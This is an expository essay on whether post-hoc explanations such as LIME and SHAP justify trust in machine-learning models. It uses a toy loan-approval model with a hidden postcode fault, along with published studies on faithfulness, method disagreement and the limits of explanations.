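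Researchers mostly measure perceived trust, or how much people say or feel they trust a model. Of the 90 studies that Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, 60 used surveys and questionnaires. Jacovi and Miller (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust requires risk, so asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task measures neither their trust nor the model's trustworthiness.

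Trustworthiness is a property of the model. Jacovi and Miller call a model trustworthy if it can meet a "contract", a stated expectation about what it will do. The contract might be to predict repayment accurately or to treat applicants of different races equally, and a model can meet one and not the other. A model may also meet a contract only under some conditions. A medical model, for example, may do well on patients like those in its training data and badly on patients with rarer features.

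Whether the loan model is trustworthy therefore depends on the task and the group of applicants. Suppose the task is to approve applicants who will repay, and these are again exactly the applicants with both a high income and low debt. The model then makes mistakes only about applicants with a favoured postcode, so a bank could safely use it only for applicants outside the favoured postcodes.

Lee and See use the terms calibration and specificity to describe how well trust follows such differences. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, as on the cruise ship, and too little leads to disuse, as in the paper mills. Specificity is the degree to which a person trusts particular functions or situations instead of the machine as a whole. An officer who moderately trusted the whole loan model would doubt its good decisions and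 accept some of its bad ones.

Trust can also match a model's abilities by luck. Jacovi and Miller therefore call trust warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user won over by a polished interface. Good interfaces often come with good models, because projects with large budgets tend to produce both. But if someone secretly made the predictions worse, this user would trust the model as much as before. This suggests a test in which researchers measure people's trust, change how good the model is, and measure their trust again. The more their trust changes with the model's quality, the more of it was warranted. Distrust is likewise warranted when a model's failings cause it.

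In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture given soon after the banking crisis, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2009) points out that trust is valuable to the people who place it only if they place it well, although misplaced trust can be very valuable to those who deceive them. She thinks an audit is worth having only if it shows who is trustworthy and who isn't. Other people's trust is no substitute for that evidence because, she says, 50,000 people can buy a biscuit and all be wrong.

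O'Neill adds two difficulties that also apply to models. First, evidence of untrustworthiness is hard to get because untrustworthy people have to hide it, and a company selling a faulty model may have the same motive. Second, the evidence has to be intelligible to people who aren't experts, and much of what auditors and hospitals produce is not. A short list of influential features is easy to understand, but it is less clear that it separates good models from bad ones.

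### Three cases

A bank's officers might refuse to use a very accurate loan model. The model's trustworthiness would be high, while perceived trust and reliance would be close to zero. An explanation could benefit the bank without improving the model, if it gave the officers a sound reason to start using it.

In the running example, the faulty model can still have an explanation that pleases the officer. The approved applicant's anchor, "high income and low debt", agrees with everything she knows about lending. Her experience may not protect her from trusting the model. Han and Ektefaie (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, found that experts in a subject based their trust in explanations on agreement with what they already knew, whereas laypeople based theirs on how faithful the explanations were to the model.

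Jacovi and Miller's test shows what is wrong with the officer's trust. Suppose the bank repairs the model by dropping the postcode bonus:

f = 0.2 + 0.4·I·D

The anchor for this applicant would still be "high income and low debt". An officer who relied on the anchor would trust the repaired model no more than the faulty one, so her trust in the faulty one was unwarranted.

An explanation can also have no content. The officer's screen might read, "The model compared this application with patterns in past data", which would be true of almost any decision by almost any model. Such sentences can still affect people's trust. In *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, a review of user studies, Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020) report that Eiband and colleagues found little difference in trust between real explanations and "placebic" ones, which only have the form of an explanation. The study had only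 30 participants.

Any trust that comes from an empty sentence is unwarranted, even when the model is excellent. The officer who trusts an excellent model for a bad reason comes to no harm, and her trust is at the right level. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. But if the next model were bad, the same sentence would reassure her again, and she would come to harm.

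### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument against treating explanations as grounds for trust is short:

1. A post-hoc method leaves the model unchanged.
2. Whether a model is trustworthy depends on what it will do in its task.
3. So explaining a model does not make it more trustworthy.
4. Explanations often raise people's trust.
5. So when trust rises in this way, the rise matches no change in the model.

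*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* makes much of the same argument. A user's ability to judge a system does not make the system more accurate or reliable, and can at best make the person's use of it more so. The evidence for step 4 is modest. Atf and Lewis put the correlation between explainability and trust at about 0.20.

The history of the field gives a reason to take step 5 seriously. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) traces the habit of pairing explanations with trust to developers who wanted the public to accept their products. In 2000, Herlocker and colleagues tested which explanations made consumers more willing to accept a computer's recommendations. By 2006, Pu and Chen were writing about "trust-inducing interfaces". Davis and colleagues compare designing an explanation to maximise trust with "metric hacking",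 because it can push trust above the level that experience with the system would produce. If a designer tries out ten explanations and keeps the one that people find most convincing, the gain in trust comes from the selection, and the designer could do the same with a worse model.

### Objections to the steps

Developers often do change a model after reading explanations of it, which seems to contradict step 1. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys systems that depend on this. One of them, EluciDebug, helps people sort email into work and personal messages. It shows users which words the classifier relies on and how heavily, and lets them raise or lower a word's importance. Its users understood the classifier better and adapted it to their needs more quickly. Other systems turn the user's corrections into new training data,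 or add a term to the training objective so that the model learns to follow them.

In each of these systems, the user's correction changes the model, and the explanation only shows the user where to make it. (EluciDebug also works with a simple classifier whose weights it can display directly, so its success is weak evidence about LIME or SHAP.) The corrected model then needs its own evaluation. If the bank deletes the postcode column and retrains, the new model may recover much the same information from a correlated column. Step 1 therefore holds, but explanations can still help developers. Afroogh and colleagues, among the harshest recent critics, accept that explanations can help with debugging and direct their criticism at those meant to inform users' trust.

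People also expect more from a bank than correct predictions, which casts some doubt on step 2. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which Jacovi and Miller use as a source of possible contracts, include transparency and redress as well as accuracy and reliability. If a bank has promised to tell applicants why it refused them, adding explanations makes it better at keeping that promise, though no better at predicting who will repay. This doesn't affect the argument when the contract concerns predictions, and most people who ask whether they can trust a loan model probably have predictions in mind.

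The objection to step 3 is harder to dismiss, because a person and a model may do better together once the person has an explanation. An officer who accepts all the loan model's decisions is right about five of the eight kinds of applicant. Suppose she learns from a set of explanations that a favoured postcode is enough for approval. She can then check income and debt herself for applicants from favoured postcodes and accept the model's decisions about everyone else, which makes her right about all eight kinds. She could manage without the model in this small example, but in a realistic case with hundreds of features she couldn't do the whole job alone.

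Jacovi and Miller describe a similar case, in which a model is right only half the time but an explanation reveals the groups for which it is right more often. They conclude that explanations can make the AI itself more trustworthy. That depends on whether one counts the explanation as part of the AI. The loan model is still just as wrong about the favoured postcodes, and an automated system that used it without the officer would make the same bad loans. It seems clearer to attribute the improvement to the officer and the model as a team, and to test them as a team. Davis and colleagues recommend comparing people who have the model and the explanation with people who have only the model. They cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which people identified trees from photographs of leaves. People who had only the model did about as well as the model by itself, and people who also had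 explanations did better than either.

One objection to step 4 is that explanations sometimes lower trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports a user study that combined three levels of model accuracy with three levels of explanation fidelity. Participants trusted the systems without explanations most. At the middle level of accuracy, about 76%, unfaithful explanations reduced trust but faithful ones did not. Step 4 includes the word "often", so this result doesn't refute it. The result also supports the argument in one respect, because people's trust in equally accurate models differed depending on the explanation.

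Users can also benefit from trusting a model less. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of user studies, notes that many researchers assume explanations will increase trust. It takes its name for this assumption, the "explainability-trust hypothesis", from *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* by Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021). The survey objects that an explanation may reveal a problem nobody had noticed, in which case the user ought to trust the model less. Researchers who want people to trust a system tend to neglect this use of explanations, although Ribeiro and his colleagues included it when they introduced LIME. Explanations that lowered trust in faulty models and left trust in sound ones unchanged would do what O'Neill asks of an audit.

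### What a blood test has in common with an explanation

Critics usually want a stronger conclusion than step 5, namely that explanations cannot establish trustworthiness. Afroogh and colleagues would have users base their trust on systematic verification and certification by experts instead of explanations. Bigdeli et al. (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, write that even in the best case "explainability does not imply trustworthiness". *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports a related complaint from Ghassemi and colleagues, that explaining how a model reached its output does not show that the user ought to accept it.

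None of this follows from steps 1 to 5 alone. A blood test also leaves the patient unchanged. A normal result makes the doctor more confident that the patient is healthy, although the patient is no healthier than before the test. Nobody thinks this makes blood tests worthless. Likewise, an audit doesn't change the accounts it checks.

The doctor's confidence is reasonable because the result would probably have been different if the patient had been ill. To show that explanations cannot establish trustworthiness, a critic therefore needs to add the premise that the explanation would have looked much the same if the model had been bad. Steps 1 to 5 don't contain or imply that premise, because they concern what explaining does to a model rather than what an explanation reveals about it.

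In the loan example, the premise is true of some methods and false of others. The faulty model and the repaired one both give the approved applicant 0.6, and her anchor and closest counterfactuals are the same for both. An officer with only these explanations could not tell which model the bank was using. LIME and SHAP would give the officer different numbers for the two models. With the independent 50/50 background, SHAP gives the postcode −0.15 in the faulty model and 0 in the repaired one, and LIME's coefficient for it falls from 0.3 to 0. The officer would still have to avoid misreading the −0.15 as a penalty.

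### How much a reassuring explanation is worth

Bayes' rule lets us treat the missing premise as a matter of degree. It gives the probability of a hypothesis after we see some evidence, based on its probability beforehand and how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. The figures in the following calculation are invented.

Suppose a bank buys models from suppliers, and 70% of the models on offer are sound. An officer reads explanations of one of them and finds them either alarming, because they point to something like a patient ID or a postcode, or reassuring. Alarming explanations appear for 20% of faulty models and for 1% of sound ones. The remaining 80% of faulty models and 99% of sound ones produce reassuring explanations. If the officer is reassured, the probability that the model is sound is

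P(sound | reassuring) = (0.70 × 0.99) / (0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.693 / 0.933 ≈ 0.74

If she is alarmed, it is

P(sound | alarming) = (0.70 × 0.01) / (0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.007 / 0.067 ≈ 0.10

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 700 are sound and 300 are faulty. The explanations are alarming for 67 models, of which 60 are faulty. They are reassuring for the other 933, which still include 240 faulty models.

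With these rates, the procedure gives good warnings but poor reassurance. An alarm should make the bank stop and investigate. A reassuring result changes the probability by only four percentage points, so an officer who felt almost certain after one would have gone far beyond her evidence. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, connect trust with not needing to monitor a system during use, but about one in four of the models with reassuring results here would still badly need monitoring.

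For a reassuring explanation to raise the probability that the model is sound from 0.70 to 0.95, alarming explanations would have to appear for about 88% of faulty models, with the rate for sound models still at 1%. If alarming explanations appeared equally often for faulty and sound models, the probability would stay at 0.70 whichever explanation the officer read, and this is the premise missing from the critic's argument. The real rates have to come from experiments in which researchers plant a fault in a model and count how often people find it.

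Reading more explanations of the same model helps less when they repeat the same evidence. Every applicant with a high income, low debt and no favoured postcode has the same anchor, so an officer who reads it ten times learns no more than one who reads it once. If ten reassuring explanations were instead independent pieces of evidence, they would together raise a probability of 0.70 to about 0.95.

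The calculation is also relevant to step 4. Across all 1,000 models, the new probabilities still average 0.70, because the many small increases balance the few large decreases. People who start with the right level of trust and respond correctly to explanations should therefore not become more trusting on average. If a group's average trust rises over a representative set of models, either the group started out too suspicious or some of the increase is unwarranted.

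### Peters's defence of explanations as usable checks

The philosopher Uwe Peters accepts that post-hoc explanations are imperfect but argues that people can still use them as checks. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), he replies to Inkeri Koskinen, who holds that scientists cannot rationally trust results from opaque AI because nobody can take informed responsibility for how the system reached them. In her view, post-hoc explanations do not give other researchers what they need to judge whether a result is valid.

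Peters answers that Koskinen's standard would rule out trusting human scientists as well. He imagines a neuroradiologist who makes a preliminary diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She justifies it by citing the amyloid plaques, her training on thousands of scans, and the high accuracy of her earlier classifications. Most people would accept this as a good justification, even though nobody can see into her mind to confirm that she based her diagnosis on the plaques, and she can't be sure of it herself. Peters argues that if her reasons are good enough, similar reasons given for an AI system's output may be good enough too.

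He also denies that developers have to take an explanation on faith. They can test whether the features it highlights really drive the model's output, and he lists six ways of doing so:

- apply a method such as LIME to different models trained on the same data, and see whether the explanations differ;
- see whether several methods highlight similar features;
- mask the highlighted features and measure how much the model's performance drops;
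- change particular features and observe the effect on the output, or model the causal relationships explicitly;
- add noise or use different subsets of the data, and see whether the explanation stays stable;
- make small changes to the highlighted features and measure how sensitive the output is to them.

Peters concedes that no single method is foolproof, but thinks that several together can justify confidence in the features they highlight. Developers can then check whether sensitive features such as race or gender influence the output when they shouldn't. He describes a cycle in which developers use SHAP to find features with little or no influence, remove or change them, retrain the model and run SHAP again to confirm the result. Some uncertainty will remain, as it does in all empirical science, and Peters suggests that the degree of trust should depend on how much remains.

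This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the missing premise is true of every explanation. If a developer can see from SHAP values that a model uses race, the explanation would have looked different had the model not used it. The suggestion that trust comes in degrees also fits the Bayesian calculation, where even weak evidence changes the probability.

However, his six tests are too narrow to support his conclusion. They help to establish that an explanation is true of the model, but a true explanation can still fail to distinguish a faulty model from a sound one. The approved applicant's anchor would pass the tests that alter features, because removing either her high income or her low debt reverses the decision. It would also pass them for the repaired model. A developer who compared methods and treated every disagreement as an error would reject accurate explanations, such as those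 in which LIME and SHAP give the postcode opposite signs.

The neuroradiologist's justification is also only partly an explanation. She explains her diagnosis by pointing to the plaques, but her training and her record of accurate classifications are evidence of her general competence. Few patients would be satisfied by a doctor who could point to plaques but had no such record. Peters says that reliability alone is not enough for trust, but his conditions for trusting developers still require an accurate model that experts have verified and validated, continued monitoring, and sufficiently faithful explanations. A bank that met these conditions would have compared the loan model's approvals with actual repayments, and the unpaid loans in the favoured postcodes would have revealed the fault even if every explanation had looked reassuring.

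## Whether an explanation is true of the model

All six of Peters's tests check whether an explanation is true of the model it describes. A bank needs to know this first, because a false explanation could hide the postcode rule or make a sound model look faulty. This is hard to check because a tester has no independent account of the black box to compare the explanation with.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

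An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model does, and its plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. Suppose the bank's screen shows "high income and low debt" for everyone the model approves. Officers would find this convincing, but it would be false for an applicant who had neither and was approved because of a favoured postcode. "Favoured postcode" would be a faithful explanation for this applicant, but most lenders would think it absurd.

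Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often confuse faithfulness with plausibility. They rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing explanations with human reasons has the same drawback. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that highlight the words behind their predictions, treats agreement with the words people highlight as evidence of plausibility only.

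Measuring whether people make better decisions with an explanation also doesn't show whether the explanation is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights because the wrong answers would look odd, even though the highlights would never correctly explain how the model reached its answer.

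Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of a model's true reasoning process, which queries cannot reveal. A program that stored the eight rows of the loan table and looked up each applicant would give the same scores as the formula, and LIME and SHAP would produce the same explanations for both programs. This hardly matters to a bank, because every applicant gets the same decision either way. Most tests of model-agnostic methods therefore focus on behaviour and check whether the model's output changes in the way the explanation implies.

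### Tests that remove features

If an explanation ranks income first, removing income should change the model's score a lot. A tester draws a deletion curve by removing the features one at a time, from most to least important, and recording the score after each step. For an insertion curve, the tester starts with every feature removed and puts them back in the same order. A better ranking makes the deletion curve fall faster and the insertion curve rise faster.

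For the approved applicant, LIME ranked income and debt above postcode with a small neighbourhood, but put postcode first with a large one. If averages over the 50/50 background stand in for the removed features, removing income, then debt, then postcode takes her score from 0.60 to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.45. Removing postcode, then income, then debt takes it to 0.75, 0.55 and 0.45. The score falls sooner in the first order, so the ranking from the small neighbourhood does better on the test.

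Two related measures, which ERASER uses, suit explanations that highlight part of the input:

comprehensiveness = f(whole input) − f(input without the highlighted part)

sufficiency = f(whole input) − f(highlighted part alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the model relies on the highlighted part, and low sufficiency, because it relies on little else. If the explanation highlights the applicant's high income and low debt, comprehensiveness is 0.30 and sufficiency is −0.15. Sufficiency is negative because her score rises when an average postcode replaces her own.

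All these tests have to put something in place of what they remove, and the choice affects the result:

| Stand-in for the removed feature | Change in score without income | Change in score without postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −0.4 | 0 |
| Background average | −0.2 | +0.15 |
| The opposite value | −0.4 | +0.3 |

With zeros, the postcode looks irrelevant to this applicant, but only because her postcode is coded as zero already.

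A more serious weakness is that removing features creates inputs unlike any the model was trained on. A sentence with words missing may be ungrammatical, and a photograph with a patch missing has a grey hole in it. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, point out that tables have this problem too. Developers often split a feature such as occupation into a separate yes/no column for each job, and a method that fills in these columns independently can produce a person with two occupations. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, cite a similar finding by Hooker and colleagues that shuffling features can force a model to extrapolate into regions where it had no training data. When the score drops after a deletion, the tester can't tell whether the model relied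 on the feature or reacted badly to a strange input.

One remedy is to retrain the model without the supposedly important features and see how much worse it gets. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that people who need to explain a black box can often only query it. Retraining also produces a different model, so the result may not apply to the one the bank uses.

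Strange inputs also make the scores easy to manipulate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits the fact that a program can usually distinguish a text with missing words from a complete one, and can respond differently to each. On a dataset of questions about medical trials, the manipulation raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen highlights from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's performance on complete texts. Random highlights contain no information about how a model works, so a high score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

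The measures can also contradict one another. One deletion test counts how many words a tester must remove to reverse the model's decision. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the explanations that do best on this test can do worst on sufficiency. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

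### Tests with a known answer or a known pattern

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by explaining a model they already understand. In *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang used small neural networks that software can break down exactly into linear formulas, each valid in one region of the inputs. They trained the networks on German credit data and compared the top five features from LIME and SHAP with the exact local coefficients for 50 cases. Agreement fell as the networks became more complicated. In a network with 634 regions, each method put, on average, fewer than one of the five features in the right position.

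Part of this gap, however, may not be error. A local coefficient shows what a tiny change to the input would do to the output, while SHAP compares the case with a background, so even a perfect SHAP calculation could rank the features differently. LIME's default neighbourhood may also cover many regions. The most complicated networks had overfitted their training data, so a careful developer would probably not have used them.

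In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) borrowed a technique that software engineers use when they don't know a program's correct output. The engineers check whether several outputs are related as they should be. The researchers trained 85 models on each of two datasets, one on house prices and one on wine quality, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. They then shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount and compared the effect on the prediction with the importance that SHAP or LIME had given the feature.

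| Result | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top feature failed to move the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Rank correlation between importance and effect | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| "Irrelevant" features that still changed the prediction or explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Ratio of the top two importances did not match the ratio of their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

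Random importances would have a rank correlation of about zero, so the explanations do contain information about the models. A reader could reasonably use them to separate the most important features from the least important, at least for the house prices. It would be unwise to infer that a feature with twice the importance has twice the effect, or that a feature near zero doesn't matter. Differences between two models' explanations were even less reliable. When SHAP gave two models different top features, 76% of the comparisons for houses and 66% for wine did not show the difference in sensitivity that the explanations implied.

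Spieker and colleagues add that a failed check does not always mean a faulty explanation. In the loan model, SHAP gave income a value of zero when it compared the approved applicant with a reference person who also had a high income, but her score would drop from 0.6 to 0.2 if her income fell. The check for irrelevant features would count this as a failure, although SHAP correctly accounted for the difference between the two people.

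Another common test is whether similar cases get similar explanations. Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, report that small, realistic changes to an input can shift SHAP values a lot. This is a problem if the model's behaviour barely changes, but sometimes the explanation should change. If the approved applicant had high debt, the SHAP value of her income would fall from 0.15 to 0.05 with the 50/50 background, although her income would be unchanged. The fall is correct because high income and low debt raise the score only in combination.

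### Why explanations of the same prediction differ

Data scientists often notice these problems when two explanations conflict. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Such conflicts can come from sampling noise, from different background data, or from methods that answer different questions, and more computation reduces only the noise.

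#### Sampling noise

Kernel SHAP estimates its averages from a random sample, so a second run can give a different result. To measure this, Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP on the same trained model five times for each person, using a different random sample of 100 background rows each time, and compared every pair of runs. For a neural network on a large credit dataset, the top feature differed in 43% of the comparisons. For 68% of the 9,000 applicants, the top feature was not the same in all five runs. On the much smaller German credit dataset, the corresponding figures were 4% and 8%.

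Their opening example is a German applicant whom the model rated a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. In one run, the top three features were loan size, number of existing credits and loan length. In another, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. Anyone given one of these lists as the reason for a refusal would not have known that the other existed. This applicant is an extreme case, though. For the typical applicant in the same dataset, three features each made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

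The values themselves changed very little between runs. Almost none of the comparisons looked unstable by a standard measure of distance that adds up the squared differences. But when several features have nearly equal values, a tiny change can reorder them, and most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation.

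A bigger sample reduces the noise. On the large credit dataset, raising the number of background rows from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of comparisons with a different top three from 49% to 19%. On a small diabetes dataset, using all 313 training rows removed almost all the disagreement. But bigger samples take more computing time, and a single run for the 9,000 applicants already took about 24 hours on one graphics processor with 100 rows.

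#### Different backgrounds

Stable results can be obtained with less computation by summarising the training data with a clustering algorithm and using 100 representative points as the background. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs much more alike, but the results could be far from those obtained with the full training data. Choosing explanations by their stability can therefore favour the less accurate ones. For a decision tree on the large credit dataset, the top three features differed from the full-data version in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for ordinary random samples.

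The SHAP values would be wrong, at least for an analyst who wanted to approximate the full-data answer. Hwang and colleagues hesitate to call the difference an error, because a new background changes the quantity SHAP estimates. This also happened in the loan example, where income's attribution was 0.2 or 0 depending on the reference person. Both values were exact, so more sampling would not make them agree. The bank has to decide whom to compare the applicant with.

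#### Different questions

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four that use gradients. They took enough samples that more would have made little difference, or far more than earlier work recommended, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement they found. One of their models was a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk categories from seven features. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs, where both used the same patches as features, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

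*Explainability is Not a Game* uses a small example to show how much two questions can differ. A college's model predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. It predicts 1 for every honours student. Among other students, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban households, 4 for other arts students, and 0 for everyone else. The prediction to explain is the 1 it gives an honours student from an urban household who studies science.

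A student's honours status guarantees the model's prediction for her, whatever her other features. Yet if all types of student are equally common, her exact SHAP values are 0 for honours status, about +0.08 for living in an urban household and −0.50 for studying science. The article concludes that SHAP values can seriously mislead people about which features matter.

The zero for "honours student" makes sense as part of a comparison with the average prediction, which is about 1.42. Learning that she is an honours student lowers the expected number of activities if her subject is unknown, but raises it from 0.5 to 1 if she is already known to study science. These effects cancel out when averaged over all possible orders. SHAP has therefore correctly divided the gap between 1 and 1.42, but it would badly mislead a reader who wants to know what the prediction depends on, whereas an anchor search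 would immediately return "honours student".

An analyst can respond to each cause differently, by rerunning a noisy explanation with more samples, choosing a background that fits the purpose, or deciding which question needs an answer. Few practitioners seem to be this systematic. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations in a separate study, in 86% of responses they described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they did not know how to choose.

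#### When methods agree

Peters suggests checking whether several methods highlight similar features. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, give a reason to be careful with this test. They studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using a tool that breaks its internal activity down into thousands of components. They trained simple classifiers to tell from these components whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. SHAP and two gradient-based methods then rated how much each component mattered to the classifiers. (This experiment needed access to the inside of the language model, unlike the model-agnostic uses of SHAP.)

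To check the ratings, Xie and Al-Moubayed strengthened each of 116 components inside the language model and measured how far this shifted its next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful". With a linear classifier, the rank correlation between a component's SHAP importance and the size of its effect was about 0.26. For the direction of the effect, the correlation was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Results were similar when the classifier was a small neural network. With that classifier, the three methods' ratings correlated much more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than any of them did with the measured effects.

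The low figures don't necessarily show that SHAP was unfaithful, because SHAP explained the classifiers, whereas the effects came from the language model. A classifier may use a component in a way that the language model does not. The experiment is more convincing as a warning that methods with the same target and similar assumptions can all give the same answer, even when that answer is a poor guide to the system people care about.

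### Rudin's dilemma and Fleisher's reply

A bank can remove the noise, name its background and ask the right question, and still get an explanation that is wrong for some applicants. Rudin argues that a simple explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model on every input would be equivalent to it, and the bank could use the explanation and discard the black box. If the explanation is right for 90% of applicants, the bank may not know which 10% it gets wrong.

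The loan model illustrates both halves of the dilemma. The short rule used earlier as a global surrogate reproduces all eight decisions, so the bank could make them without the original formula. The best linear surrogate gets one of the eight wrong.

The dilemma applies most strongly to explanations that imitate the model, such as LIME's formula or a global surrogate. Other explanations can be true without covering everything the model does. For example, "The bank would have declined you if your income had not been high" is exactly true of the approved applicant, but its weakness is that it covers no one else.

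Jacovi and Goldberg agree that perfect faithfulness can't be achieved. They think researchers waste effort by repeatedly finding counterexamples to show that a method isn't strictly faithful. They argue it would be more useful to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of similar inputs.

The philosopher Will Fleisher goes further and argues that an explanation can be useful partly because of what it gets wrong. He accepts that simple explanations work differently from the models they describe and sometimes contradict them, but scientists often learn from false models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats a gas as molecules that never interact. No such gas exists, but the law predicts pressure well under many conditions and helps students understand gases better. To study why vampire bats share food, biologists have used a model with an infinite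 population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are false, but they make it possible to see how returning a favour benefits a bat in the long run.

Fleisher calls such deliberate falsehoods idealisations and argues that LIME's falsehoods are idealisations too. LIME's short weighted sum is simple enough to grasp. Setting small influences to zero shows the reader that they make no important difference, much as the ideal gas law does by leaving out the forces between molecules. By considering only small changes to the case, LIME can focus on changes that an applicant might make. Understanding also comes in degrees, so an imperfect explanation can still provide some.

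This is a persuasive answer to the claim that a simplified explanation can never provide understanding, but it leaves open whether a given explanation does. Fleisher would judge explanations by the standards scientists apply to their own models, such as how well they fit the evidence and what they can predict. He concedes that the disagreement between methods is a reason to worry that many current explanations fall short of those standards.

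Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law breaks down, and they have a more accurate equation for those conditions. Most explanations lack this guidance. For example, someone who reads a LIME explanation seldom knows how far from the applicant it still holds, or what to use instead.

### When an imperfect explanation is good enough

Fleisher mainly defends the claim that such explanations can provide understanding, but the bank's managers want to know whether to trust the model. An explanation may be good enough for one purpose but not the other. Whether it is good enough for the managers depends largely on whether they are looking for a fault or trying to rule one out.

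All the linear surrogate's scores are off by 0.1, but postcode has the largest coefficient, which should alarm a manager who thinks postcodes have no place in lending. The manager can check the model directly by submitting the same application twice, with different postcodes, and seeing whether the score changes. The manager needs the surrogate only to decide what to test, and an idealisation works well for that.

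Now suppose the manager accepts some influence from postcodes, as long as nobody gets a loan because of their postcode alone. The bank approves people with a favoured postcode, a low income and high debt, but the surrogate would decline them, so the manager would see no problem. This is the surrogate's only wrong decision, and it hides the fault the manager wanted to rule out.

This could easily happen with real models. A simple explanation is most accurate about the behaviour that matters most on average, and a serious fault may affect only a few unusual cases. High overall fidelity is therefore weak evidence that the model has no such fault. The manager could follow Jacovi and Goldberg's advice and measure the surrogate's fidelity for the group in question, here people whose only advantage is a favoured postcode. But that requires running the model on those people, and its outputs would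 reveal the fault without the surrogate.

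## What a true explanation leaves undetermined

The linear surrogate did not reveal the postcode fault because it was inaccurate for the people the fault affects. Even an accurate explanation can fail to reveal the fault, because several different models can be consistent with it, including some without the fault.

### Two models that share an explanation

Suppose another supplier offers the bank a second model:

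g = 0.3·I + 0.3·D + 0.3·P

The original model is f. Under g, the bank still approves every score above 0.45, so an applicant needs any two of the three features.

| High income (I) | Low debt (D) | Favoured postcode (P) | Score from f | Score from g | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | both decline |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | both decline |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | both decline |
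| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | both approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | f approves, g declines |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | both approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | both approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | both approve |

The models disagree only about people with a low income, high debt and a favoured postcode. The manager who objects only to loans given on postcode alone could accept g but not f.

The approved applicant's explanations would not help this manager choose. Both models give her 0.6, and both average 0.45 over the table. Because g is a plain sum, each of its SHAP values is the feature's coefficient times the gap between her value and the background average of 0.5:

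- income: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15
- debt: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15
- postcode: 0.3 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.15

These are exactly the values she gets from f. Her one-change counterfactuals also match. If she lacked either the high income or the low debt, f would give her 0.2 and g would give her 0.3, and the bank would decline her under both models. With a favoured postcode, both models would give her 0.9.

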